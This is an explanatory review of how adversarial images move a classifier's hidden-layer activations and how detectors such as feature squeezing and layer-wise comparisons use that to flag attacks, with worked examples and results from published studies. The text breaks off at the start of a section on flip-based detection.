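# Detecting adversarial images from differences in a network's internal activations

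## Adversarial images, hidden layers and the missing original

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network misclassifies it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network classifies as a whale and an altered copy that looks much the same but is classified as a turtle. Adversarial images matter wherever a machine acts on what a camera records, as in driving, medical diagnosis or face recognition.

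One response is to make the classifier itself harder to fool, usually by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial images. This helps, but only partly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it still classified only 46% of the images correctly under a strong attack. Many other defences failed outright, and Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, say these failures led researchers to work on detection as well. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags incoming images that look adversarial. Some detectors examine the pixels. Others examine the numbers the classifier computes between the pixels and the label, because a small change in the picture can become a large change in those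 numbers.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour picture has three per pixel. The network passes this list through layers, each made of many neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The usual function in image networks, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a neuron with inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, weights 1, −2 and 3, and a constant of −0.5 has a sum of 0.2 − 1.0 + 2.7 − 0.5 = 1.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged. This output is the neuron's activation for that image.

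The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the whole classifier as a chain of functions:

F(x) = softmax(Fₙ(… F₂(F₁(x)) …))

Here x is the image and F₁ to Fₙ are the layers. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The class with the largest number becomes the label. Stopping the chain after layer k gives a vector of all the activations in that layer, which is the image's representation at layer k. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers.

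Eniser and colleagues argue that an adversarial image must leave some trace in a network's hidden layers. The image changes the label, so it must change the activations in the output layer, and those can only change if activations in earlier layers do. The argument is sound, but it shows only that the activations differ from those for the clean image (the picture before anyone altered it to fool the network). The difference could still be small, or impossible to recognise without the clean image for comparison.

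*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation of how such a small alteration can move the activations so far. Suppose a neuron takes input from n pixel values through weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every value by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, moves the neuron's sum by ε × m × n. This change can be large even when ε is tiny, because n can be enormous. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 (a figure chosen for illustration) and a shift of 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the sum moves by about 5.9.

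Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its pushes up and down mostly cancel, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with random shifts of the same size added. It still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for their ordinary network.

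### How small is small

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an altered image z as adversarial if the network classifies the clean image x correctly but gives z a different class, the distance between x and z is at most ε, and z is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "turtle".

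The distance is almost always one of these:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up, take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

If an attacker changes only two values of a greyscale image, by 0.03 and −0.04, L0 is 2, L2 is 0.05 and L-infinity is 0.04. The measures can give very different results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving each by 0.031 gives an L-infinity distance of only 0.031 but an L2 distance of about 1.7, which is more than the L2 distance of turning one greyscale pixel from black to white. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and already widely used.

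When comparing results, the limit matters as much as the measure. Croce and Hein attack one CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity limit of 0.031. Eniser and colleagues list a single limit of 0.3 for their L-infinity attacks, and their experiments cover both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A change of that size leaves a black-and-white digit readable, but on a colour photograph it is about ten times the limit that Croce and Hein use and should be much easier to detect.

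### The attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and an attacker with the network's weights can compute the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Attacks that need such inside knowledge are called white-box attacks, while black-box attacks use only the classifier's outputs.

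Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM takes very little compute, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that it underestimates a network's worst-case vulnerability. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller FGSM steps and clips the total change so that no pixel changes by more than ε.

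Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar to BIM. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) gives two differences: PGD starts from a random point inside the limit, and after each step it projects the image back to the nearest allowed point instead of clipping it. Projecting and clipping are equivalent under an L-infinity limit, so only the random start differs in that case. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the runs for any one image ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD became the usual test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack.

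DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, looks for the smallest L2 change that flips the label. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. The original algorithm has no preset bound on the size of the change, although Eniser and colleagues describe it as having one. Its changes were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

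The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) also searches for a small change, but by solving one optimisation problem that weighs the size of the change against success in changing the label. It has L0, L2 and L-infinity versions. Carlini and Wagner built it to test defensive distillation, and it succeeded on every image. The defence's designers had reported that distillation cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%.

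The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps L0 small by greedily selecting the few pixels with the most influence on the label and changing only those.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs no gradients. The attack recolours a randomly placed square of the image, queries the classifier for its class scores, and keeps the change only if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. It has L2 and L-infinity versions. It is useful against defences that merely make the gradient uninformative, since those can stop PGD without making the network safer.

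AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks: two improved versions of PGD, Square Attack, and a white-box attack called FAB. Croce and Hein designed it so that users have nothing to tune, because they had found that a badly chosen step size or loss function could make PGD fail and weak defences look strong. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and it lowered accuracy below the reported figure in all but two cases. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence, and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

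These differences affect detection. A DeepFool image sits just across a class boundary, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss and can leave the network highly confident in the wrong label. A detector that relies on adversarial images being close to a boundary will do well on DeepFool but may miss images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Eniser and colleagues raise this objection to mMutant, which flags an image when slight changes to the network change the label it assigns. This is why researchers are interested in unseen attacks, meaning attack methods absent from a detector's training data.

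### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each image a score and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. If a detector flags 920 of 1,000 adversarial images and 50 of 1,000 clean ones, its TPR is 92% and its FPR is 5%.

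With an FPR of 5%, most alarms are false when attacks are rare, as they presumably are in most uses. If 100 images in 100,000 are adversarial, the same detector catches 92 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 55 is real. A TPR therefore means little without the matching FPR. Lowering the threshold raises both. Calibration means choosing the threshold from the scores of clean images to keep false alarms to a set rate.

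Researchers use the AUC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random clean one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. With adversarial scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and clean scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the adversarial image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Because the AUC covers every threshold, including those with too many false alarms to be usable, a detector with a high AUC can still have a low TPR at an FPR of 1%.

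Eniser and colleagues exclude clean images that the network misclassifies and altered images that fail to fool it. Their TPR is therefore the share of successful attacks that the detector catches. A TPR that also included failed attacks would measure something different.

Finally, a score depends on what the attacker knows. A static attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. An adaptive attacker knows the detector, including its internal parameters, and tries to fool both it and the classifier. This distinction is separate from white-box and black-box access. An attacker who has every weight of the classifier is still static if they don't know about the detector. All the attacks above are static in their ordinary form. An adaptive attack has to fit the particular detector, so, as Eniser and colleagues point out, there are no ready-made ones. A high TPR against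 PGD or AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who has studied it.

### The missing original

A researcher who makes an adversarial image in the laboratory also has the clean original. They can put both through the network and measure the distance between the two representations at each layer, called the layer gap. Dividing one layer's gap by the previous layer's gap gives the amplification. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared pairs in this way to motivate their detector and found a marked difference between attacks and harmless changes.

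A detector in use does not have both the original and the adversarial version of an image. In *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) list the newly arrived image and, in some cases, the trained network as what is available at that stage. If the image is clean, no other version exists. If it is adversarial, the original is on the attacker's computer, and the detector cannot recover it from the limit ε on the size of the change, because every picture within ε of the image is a candidate.

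The activations alone aren't enough to tell whether an image is adversarial either. A cat and a lorry produce very different representations even without an attack, so the same activation can be ordinary for one picture and suspicious for another. The layer gap avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same picture. A detector without the original needs another reference to compare the image with, and how well it works depends largely on how well that reference substitutes for the original.

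There are three main ways around the problem. A detector can compare the network's responses to the image and to a transformed copy of it, because a harmless transformation is expected to change the response to an adversarial image differently from the response to a clean one. Developers can also collect activations from many clean and attacked images in advance and train a second classifier to tell them apart, as Eniser and colleagues do. Or a detector can check whether the layers are consistent with one another. Yun and colleagues train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the representations at earlier layers from the last hidden layer's representation. They treat large errors, especially errors concentrated in a few layers, as a sign of attack.

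## How the gap between a clean image and its attacked copy grows through the layers

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers* (2018), Jonas and Evans argued that the gap between a clean image and its adversarial copy must widen somewhere between the network's input and output. The two images start close together because an attacker may change the original only slightly. If the attack succeeds, the network assigns them to different classes, so its outputs for the two must be some distance apart. They also expected a random change to produce a smaller gap than an attack on the same image.

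The argument doesn't establish how much the gap must grow, and the outputs may not have to be far apart. Suppose the clean image shows a cat, and the network gives it a logit of 2.1 for "cat" and 2.0 for "dog". The attacker can swap the two classes by lowering one logit and raising the other by slightly more than 0.05 each, an L2 distance of only about 0.07. In general, if the winning logit leads by m, the output gap must be at least m/√2. On CIFAR-10, the L2 input gap can reach about 1.7 under the L-infinity limit of 0.031, so an image with a lead below about 2.4 could in principle change class without the gap growing at all. With a lead of 10, the output gap must reach at least 7.1. The necessary growth depends on the size of the lead on the clean image, and attacks that stop just across the decision boundary, such as DeepFool, need the least.

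We also can't tell from the argument where the gap grows. Every layer might widen it a little, or one layer might cause nearly all of the growth. Anyone building a detector needs to know this to choose which layers to read.

### A network with two layers

A very small network shows how two changes of equal size can end up far apart. Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the network has two layers that both multiply their input by the same matrix:

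W = [[3, −3], [0.5, 0.5]]

In each layer, one neuron computes 3a − 3b and the other computes 0.5a + 0.5b. The network has no ReLU, so the gap depends only on the attack's change to the image, not on the image itself. A ReLU can shrink a gap but never widen it.

An attacker changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1). The first layer turns this change into (0.6, 0) and the second turns that into (1.8, 0.3). A harmless change of (0.1, 0.1) becomes (0, 0.1) and then (−0.3, 0.05). The lengths of these vectors are the layer gaps:

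| Change to the image | Gap at the input | Gap after layer 1 | Gap after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, (0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| Harmless, (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Layer 1 stretches the attack by a factor of 4.24 and shrinks the harmless change to 0.71 of its length. Layer 2 stretches both by the same factor, 3.04, so the whole difference between them arises in layer 1. An attack that follows the gradient changes the image in directions that the network stretches, which random noise mostly misses.

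A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any change. For W, it is 4.24. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, argue that these constants are greater than 1 in practice and roughly multiply from layer to layer, so a tiny change to the image can become a very large distance in the last layers. This product is only an upper limit on the growth. In the toy network it is 18, but no change grows by more than 13.1, because the change that layer 1 stretches most does not come out in the direction that layer 2 stretches most. Multiplying the constants shows that large growth is possible, but we have to measure whether attacks produce it and in which layers.

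### Measuring the gap at each layer

Jonas and Evans measured the gap on a DenseNet, a network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images, they made one copy with an untargeted FGSM attack and another with a random perturbation, then compared both copies with the original at every activation layer. They used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine distance of 0.04, while (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a distance of 0 because they point the same way. Ignoring vector length makes it easier to compare layers whose activations differ in size, but it misses any change that only scales a representation up or down.

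The distance increased through the network and was larger for the attacked copies than for the random ones, as predicted. However, FGSM is a poor test of whether a barely successful attack needs a large gap, because it always uses the full ε, even when a smaller change would be enough. Jonas and Evans set ε to 0.1 in their FGSM detection test on CIFAR-10, about three times the limit that Croce and Hein use.

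Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genomes*, found the same pattern on larger photographs. They compared the effects of FGSM, BIM and random noise inside InceptionV1, another image classifier, using 200 ImageNet images from each of 100 classes. They measured the gap by Euclidean distance and by KL divergence, which compares how the activations are distributed. Under both measures, the gap grew with depth for the attacks but stayed comparatively negligible for random noise, which did not change the labels. The gap also grows under cosine distance, so the growth is unlikely to come from the choice of measure.

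Chen and colleagues also tested attacks designed to find the smallest change that fools the network. They divided each layer's activations into a few groups, generated a picture that excites each group as strongly as possible, and stacked the pictures from all the layers into what they call an Adversarial Feature Genome. They scored how similar the genomes of the clean and attacked images looked at each layer. On a collection of flower photographs, the similarity fell with depth for all 12 combinations of three networks and four attacks (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW).

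This suggests that even attacks that make small changes to the image, such as DeepFool and CW, considerably change the activations in deep layers. The evidence is indirect because the score compares generated pictures, not the activations themselves. The trend also fluctuated when the genome had too few groups per layer, especially on ResNet50.

### Steady growth or a few large jumps

Curves like these summarise many images, so they can rise smoothly even if the gap for each image jumps at a single layer, as long as that layer varies from image to image. Yun and colleagues looked at how the gap changes from layer to layer for each pair of clean and attacked images. They assume that an attack makes the gap grow unusually fast at a few transitions between layers, and call this the "A Few Large Shifts" assumption.

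They first define a normalised gap at each layer:

dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the altered copy, zₖ is the representation at layer k, and Dₖ is the number of activations in that layer. Layer 0 is the image itself and the last layer is the logits. The amplification from one layer to the next is:

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / (dₖ + 0.0001)

The small constant prevents division by zero. Because this version uses squared distances, a gap that triples between two layers of equal size has an amplification of about 9. If we ignore the constant, the attack in the toy network has amplifications of 18 and 9.25, and the harmless change has amplifications of 0.5 and 9.25.

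The assumption is that at least one amplification exceeds a bound representing harmless changes at the same transition, and that the few largest amplifications make up much of the total.

Yun and colleagues connect this to Lipschitz constants through an inequality:

√(Aₖ × Dₖ₊₁ / Dₖ) ≤ gap at layer k+1 / gap at layer k ≤ Lₖ₊₁

Lₖ₊₁ is the Lipschitz constant of layer k+1 in the neighbourhood of the two representations, so a large amplification means the constant is at least that large. The attack on the toy network reaches the maximum amplification that layer 1 allows, √18 ≈ 4.24. Yun and colleagues call an amplification above the harmless bound a "Lipschitz violation", meaning a violation of that bound, since no attack can exceed the layer's actual constant.

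To test the assumption, they used four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13) on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for 12 combinations. They split each network into stages with seven or eight transitions between them. The harmless changes were random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. They set each bound at the mean amplification under these changes plus three standard deviations. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack.

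At least one amplification exceeded its bound for 3.57% of the harmless copies and 87.51% of the attacked ones. For the attacked copies, the largest amplification averaged 70.17% of the total. An even split would give each transition 12.5% to 14.3%.

| Networks | Most frequent place of the largest amplification | Its average share of the total | Attacked images that exceed a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
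| CIFAR-10, all four | Last hidden layer to logits | 63–90% | 90–98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNets | Third to fourth block | 51–60% | 83–84% |
| CIFAR-100, VGGs | Fourth to fifth block | 78–80% | 82–84% |
| ImageNet, ResNets | Third to fourth block | 71–76% | 85–86% |
| ImageNet, VGGs | Image to first block | 53–78% | 82–84% |

Attacked copies exceeded a bound in at least 58.41% of cases in every combination, and harmlessly changed copies in at most 9.00%, which is strong evidence that the bounds separate the two. However, Yun and colleagues set the bounds using the same three kinds of harmless change that they then tested, so other changes, such as blur or a different camera, might exceed them more often. In a related test, they combined the largest amplification with a measure of output stability. With a threshold set on noisy copies alone, the combined score flagged 65.60% of cropped images and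 54.25% of flipped ones.

The evidence that the growth is concentrated in a few places is weaker. Successive amplifications multiply, so adding them up exaggerates the largest one's share. If one transition has an amplification of 100 and seven others have 2 each, the large one makes up 88% of the sum, but the seven small ones together multiply the normalised gap by 128. Each stage also contains several layers, so an apparent jump may be several smaller steps. Yun and colleagues report the share only for attacks. In the toy network, the largest amplification makes up 66% of the total for the attack but 95% for the harmless change, so a high share doesn't necessarily indicate an attack.

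Dividing by the number of activations also affects where the largest amplification occurs. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 activations in its last hidden layer, while a CIFAR-10 classifier has 10 logits. If the distance is the same in both layers, the normalised gap still rises 51-fold because the distance is divided by 10 instead of 512. With the 100 logits used for CIFAR-100, the rise is only about fivefold, and the largest amplification usually occurs earlier in the network. The small output layer may therefore explain much of the CIFAR-10 result. The comparison with harmless changes avoids this problem because the same factor raises the bound for the transition to the logits.

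The finding that the gap is largest in the deep layers is better supported than the claim that it grows in a few jumps. The largest amplification also comes late in 10 of the 12 combinations. The exceptions are the ImageNet VGGs, where it usually comes at the first transition, so a detector that reads only the last layers would miss the step where their gap grows fastest. Yun and colleagues describe the assumption as "setting-dependent".

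### Attacks that stay within the bounds

On average, 87.51% of attacked images exceeded at least one bound, but the share varied widely between attacks. Only 0.06% of PGD images stayed within every bound, compared with 6.09% for FGSM, 20.25% for AutoAttack and 23.57% for CW. A detector that relied only on unusual amplification would miss about a fifth of the CW and AutoAttack images, even if it had the clean originals.

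The CW result fits the point about barely successful attacks, since CW makes smaller changes than PGD and may need less growth. AutoAttack is harder to explain this way because it includes two versions of PGD. Some of the images may also be failed attacks, since Yun and colleagues count every image the attacks generated.

The constant in the formula, 0.0001, may also contribute. If an attack moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of 0.5, the normalised gap at the input is about 0.00008. Because this gap is smaller than the constant, the constant cuts the first amplification by more than half.

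Yun and colleagues' logit test, which checks how much the output changes when the image changes slightly, detected 9.56% of all CW images and 11.37% of all AutoAttack images even though their amplifications were within the bounds. Most of these were on ImageNet, where they made up 19–29% of the CW and AutoAttack images, depending on the network, compared with at most 8% on the CIFAR datasets. Another 14.01% of CW images and 8.88% of AutoAttack images looked normal on both measures.

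### A large gap can be hard to recognise

A large gap helps a detector only if the attacked image has activations that clean images rarely produce. Suppose the last layer has two activations, with clean cats near (10, 0) and clean dogs near (0, 10). If an attack moves a cat from (10, 0) to (0.5, 9.5), the gap is over 13, but the attacked image is only 0.7 from the centre of the dogs, so without the original for comparison, its activations look like those of an ordinary dog.

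Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, trained a network on MNIST to gather the last-layer representations of each digit around a fixed centre. They then attacked images of other digits, aiming directly at the centre of the wrong class. The attacked images formed a cluster near that centre and overlapped with the clean images of that class. Some overlap was to be expected, given the attack's target, but the researchers also found overlap in an ordinary classifier.

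Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, examined a ResNet-18's activations for CIFAR-10 cat images that an attack had caused it to classify as dogs. In the first convolutional layer, the activations still resembled those of clean cat images. In the eleventh, they lay between those of clean cats and dogs, and in the last hidden layer, some were very close to those of clean dogs. The early layers are therefore more useful to a detector that checks whether an image looks typical of the class the network chose, because the activations there still resemble a cat's even though the label is "dog".

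Wang and colleagues conclude that layers near the output are less useful for detection, but their evidence is largely plots that reduce each representation to two dimensions. An attacked image that looks like a dog in such a plot could still be unusual in the dimensions the plot leaves out. They also directly compared detection on the image itself and on the first layer's activations, using the part of the AUC where the FPR is below 20%. On this scale, a perfect detector scores 0.2 and random scoring gives 0.02. Against high-confidence CW attacks on CIFAR-10, their detector scored 0.1881 on the images and 0.1805 on the first layer. Such a small difference between two neighbouring levels is little evidence about the deep layers.

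Chen and colleagues compared shallow and deep layers more directly by training detectors on genomes from only three shallow, three middle or three deep layers. On the flower photographs, the shallow-layer detector was correct for 92.36% of images, the middle-layer detector for 89.17% and the deep-layer detector for 80.05%. The middle layers did slightly better than the shallow ones on two other datasets, Caltech101 and Caltech256, but the deep layers came last on all three. When detectors were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, the shallow layers averaged 74.9% across the six pairings and the deep layers 62.8%. The deep layers, where the gap is largest, were thus the least useful for detection. Chen and colleagues suggest that how fast the gap changes matters more than its size, and that it changes fastest in the shallow layers.

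Failed attacks may also explain the advantage of the shallow layers. Chen and colleagues collected the genomes of all their attacked images, including those that did not fool the network, and several attacks rarely worked. On the flower photographs, FGSM fooled VGG16 only 11.76% of the time and ResNet50 only 14.89%. An alteration that does not change the label may leave a clear trace near the input but very little near the output.

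Wójcik and colleagues counted only attacked images that the network misclassified. At each of several layers, they trained a small network to reconstruct the representations of clean images. They then measured how badly it reconstructed those of attacked images, as a sign of how far these had moved from clean ones. The most informative layer for FGSM was the one after the first block. For the other attacks, including DeepFool, CW and PGD, the last two blocks were the most informative. The researchers attribute this to FGSM images leaving the range of clean images early, while images from more careful attacks stay within it for many layers.

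These findings can be reconciled if an attacked image reaches the region of the wrong class without fully matching the clean images there. Such a mismatch can show up in the reconstruction error even when it isn't visible in a two-dimensional plot. Another result from Chen and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They trained a network to decide whether an image had been attacked and to recover its original class. Against BIM on the flower photographs, it got both right for 92.26% of images using the deep layers and 42.96% using the shallow ones, so the deep layers evidently still held information about the original class.

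The choice of layer also involves a practical trade-off. Wang and colleagues point out that early layers have so many activations that normal ones are hard to model, while deep layers are easier to model but may look less unusual under attack. In *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2020) believe that attacked images stand out more in the higher layers, but their detector estimates statistics from each layer's activations, and higher layers often have fewer of them. The expected error is proportional to 1/√M for a layer with M activations, so a layer with a hundredth of the activations has ten times the error. They therefore use the statistics from all the layers together.

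## Comparing an image with a transformed copy of itself

Because the original image was unavailable, Jonas and Evans compared each incoming image with a slightly smoothed copy of itself. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) had already described a detector that used such copies, but it compared only the network's outputs.

Smoothing can restore something close to the original image because it changes the perturbation more than the picture. Suppose four neighbouring pixels all have the value 0.5 and feed a neuron through the weights 10, −10, 10 and −10, so its sum is 0. An attacker who shifts each value by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign gets 0.53, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.47, and the sum rises to 1.2. Replacing each pair of neighbours with their average returns all four values to 0.5 and the sum to 0. A cat's ear covers many pixels, so the same averaging hardly changes it.

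The copy doesn't have to match the original exactly. Call the original x, the adversarial image x′ and the transformed copy t(x′). If we measure gaps as straight-line distances, then at any layer:

gap between x′ and t(x′) ≥ gap between x′ and x − gap between t(x′) and x

If the attack moved the representation by 13 and the transformed copy's representation is within 2 of the original's, the detector measures a gap of at least 11 between the copy and x′. But if the attack's effect survives the transformation, the copy stays close to x′ and the gap is small, even if both are far from the original.

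A useful transformation must therefore change the network's prediction considerably for an adversarial image and leave it unchanged for a clean one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out these conditions in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*. They divide the candidates into those that alter pixel values (noise, smoothing, fewer colour levels, JPEG-style compression) and those that move pixels (shifts, flips, rotations, shears, zooms).

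The averaging argument doesn't apply to the second group, because a mirrored image still contains the whole perturbation. Mirroring probably weakens the perturbation's effect by lining it up with different weights from the ones the attacker fitted it to. It affects recognition of the object much less, because most networks can recognise a cat facing either way.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues argue that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that the spare detail gives attackers room to work. Squeezing removes some of it, so that many slightly different images become the same one. They tried three kinds of squeezer:

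- Bit-depth reduction rounds every value to one of a few levels. For i bits, multiply the value by 2ⁱ − 1, round to the nearest whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1 again. With 4 bits, 0.60 and 0.62 both become 0.60.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, such as 2 by 2 pixels.
- Non-local means searches a larger area for patches that look alike and averages them.

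Different squeezers undo different attacks. Rounding MNIST digits to pure black and white erases a shift of 0.3 in any pixel that was below 0.2 or above 0.8. This raised the network's accuracy on images from the L-infinity version of CW from 0% to 100%, but accuracy stayed at 0% on images from the L0 version, which changes a few pixels drastically. Median smoothing discards isolated extreme pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on L0 adversarial images from 0% to at least 85%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%.

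The detector runs the classifier on the image and on its squeezed copy, then compares the two lists of class probabilities. It uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

score(x) = Σ |p_c(x) − p_c(s(x))|

Here p_c is the probability of class c, s(x) is the squeezed copy, and the sum is over all classes. The score is 0 if the two lists of probabilities match and 2 if the network is certain of one class for x and a different class for s(x). With several squeezers, the detector uses the largest score. It flags the image if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for calibration would be flagged.

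Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry. An attacked image of a cat gets the probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and its smoothed copy gets 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The score is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.50. A clean image of a cat gets 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 before smoothing and 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 after, so it scores 0.10. Xu and colleagues' threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, which would flag only the attacked image.

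With the best combination of squeezers for each dataset, the TPR was 98.15% on MNIST (at an FPR of 3.98%), 84.53% on CIFAR-10 (4.93%) and 85.94% on ImageNet (8.33%). These figures are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues picked the combinations that did best across the same 11 attacks. They also tested on only about 50 images per attack. The TPR depends heavily on the FPR the user accepts. Lowering the FPR on CIFAR-10 to 1.28% reduced the TPR to 61.88%.

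The average hides large differences between attacks. These are the CIFAR-10 results for seven of the 11:

| Attack | Average L2 change | Average probability of the predicted class | Classified correctly after median smoothing | TPR of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.86 | 85% | 38% | 21% |
| BIM | 0.37 | 95% | 56% | 55% |
| DeepFool | 0.24 | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| CW, L-infinity | 0.45 | 98% | 84% | 98% |
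| CW, L2 | 0.29 | 98% | 87% | 100% |
| CW, L0 | 2.10 | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| JSMA | 4.95 | 43% | 84% | 84% |

Surprisingly, the detector did worst against FGSM and BIM, two of the oldest and simplest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because these attacks make larger changes than CW, while their squeezers are better suited to small changes. That could explain the result for FGSM, but not for BIM, whose changes were smaller than those of the L-infinity CW attack by both L2 and L-infinity distance. For both FGSM and BIM, smoothing often failed to restore the correct label. If the network gives the smoothed copy the same wrong label with similar probability, the two outputs agree and the score is low.

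### Averaging over all the layers

Two outputs can agree even when the representations behind them differ, so Jonas and Evans kept the squeezed copy but compared it with the image at every activation layer:

score(x) = (1/n) × Σ d(gₗ(x), gₗ(s(x)))

Here gₗ(x) is the representation at activation layer l, n is the number of such layers, d is the cosine distance, and the sum runs from l = 1 to n. With three layers and invented distances, the calculation looks like this:

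| Image | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Smoothing doesn't remove the attack, so the adversarial image and its copy are close together in layer 3. A detector that used only that layer would rate the adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean one. The average gives the opposite result, and a threshold of 0.06 would separate the two images.

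Averaging also means the designer doesn't have to choose a layer, which is useful because the best layer varies a lot between networks and attacks. But it can dilute a strong signal. If the distance rises by 0.4 in one layer out of 40 and stays the same in the others, the score rises by only 0.01.

Jonas and Evans tested the idea on their CIFAR-10 DenseNet with 10,000 FGSM images at an ε of 0.1. The best ordinary feature squeezer, which used 2 by 2 median smoothing and compared outputs, detected 12% of them, while the average over the layers detected 98%. Both had a false positive rate below 5%.

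This is a large improvement on the kind of attack that feature squeezing handled worst, but the hidden layers may not account for all of it. The new score uses cosine distance as well as more layers, unlike the old one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

The attack was also unusually strong, with an ε about six times the 0.016 that Xu and colleagues used for FGSM on the same dataset. Smoothing changes any grainy image a lot, so at this strength the detector may partly be detecting visible noise. Jonas and Evans could have tested this by comparing smoothed and unsmoothed versions of images with random noise of the same size, but they made the comparison only for clean and adversarial images. A weaker perturbation might produce much smaller distances in the early layers.

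They describe the results as preliminary. The detection test covers one single-step attack on one network and doesn't include an attacker who knows about the detector, so it doesn't show whether the method would keep its advantage against PGD or CW.

### Flips, noise, masks and redrawn images

Other detectors transform the image differently, compare it with the copy differently, or both. Most use only the network's outputs, which makes them easy to add to an existing classifier. Yun and colleagues' logit test also compares outputs, but it uses learned transformations.

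Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, mirror the image from left to right and measure the KL divergence between the two outputs:

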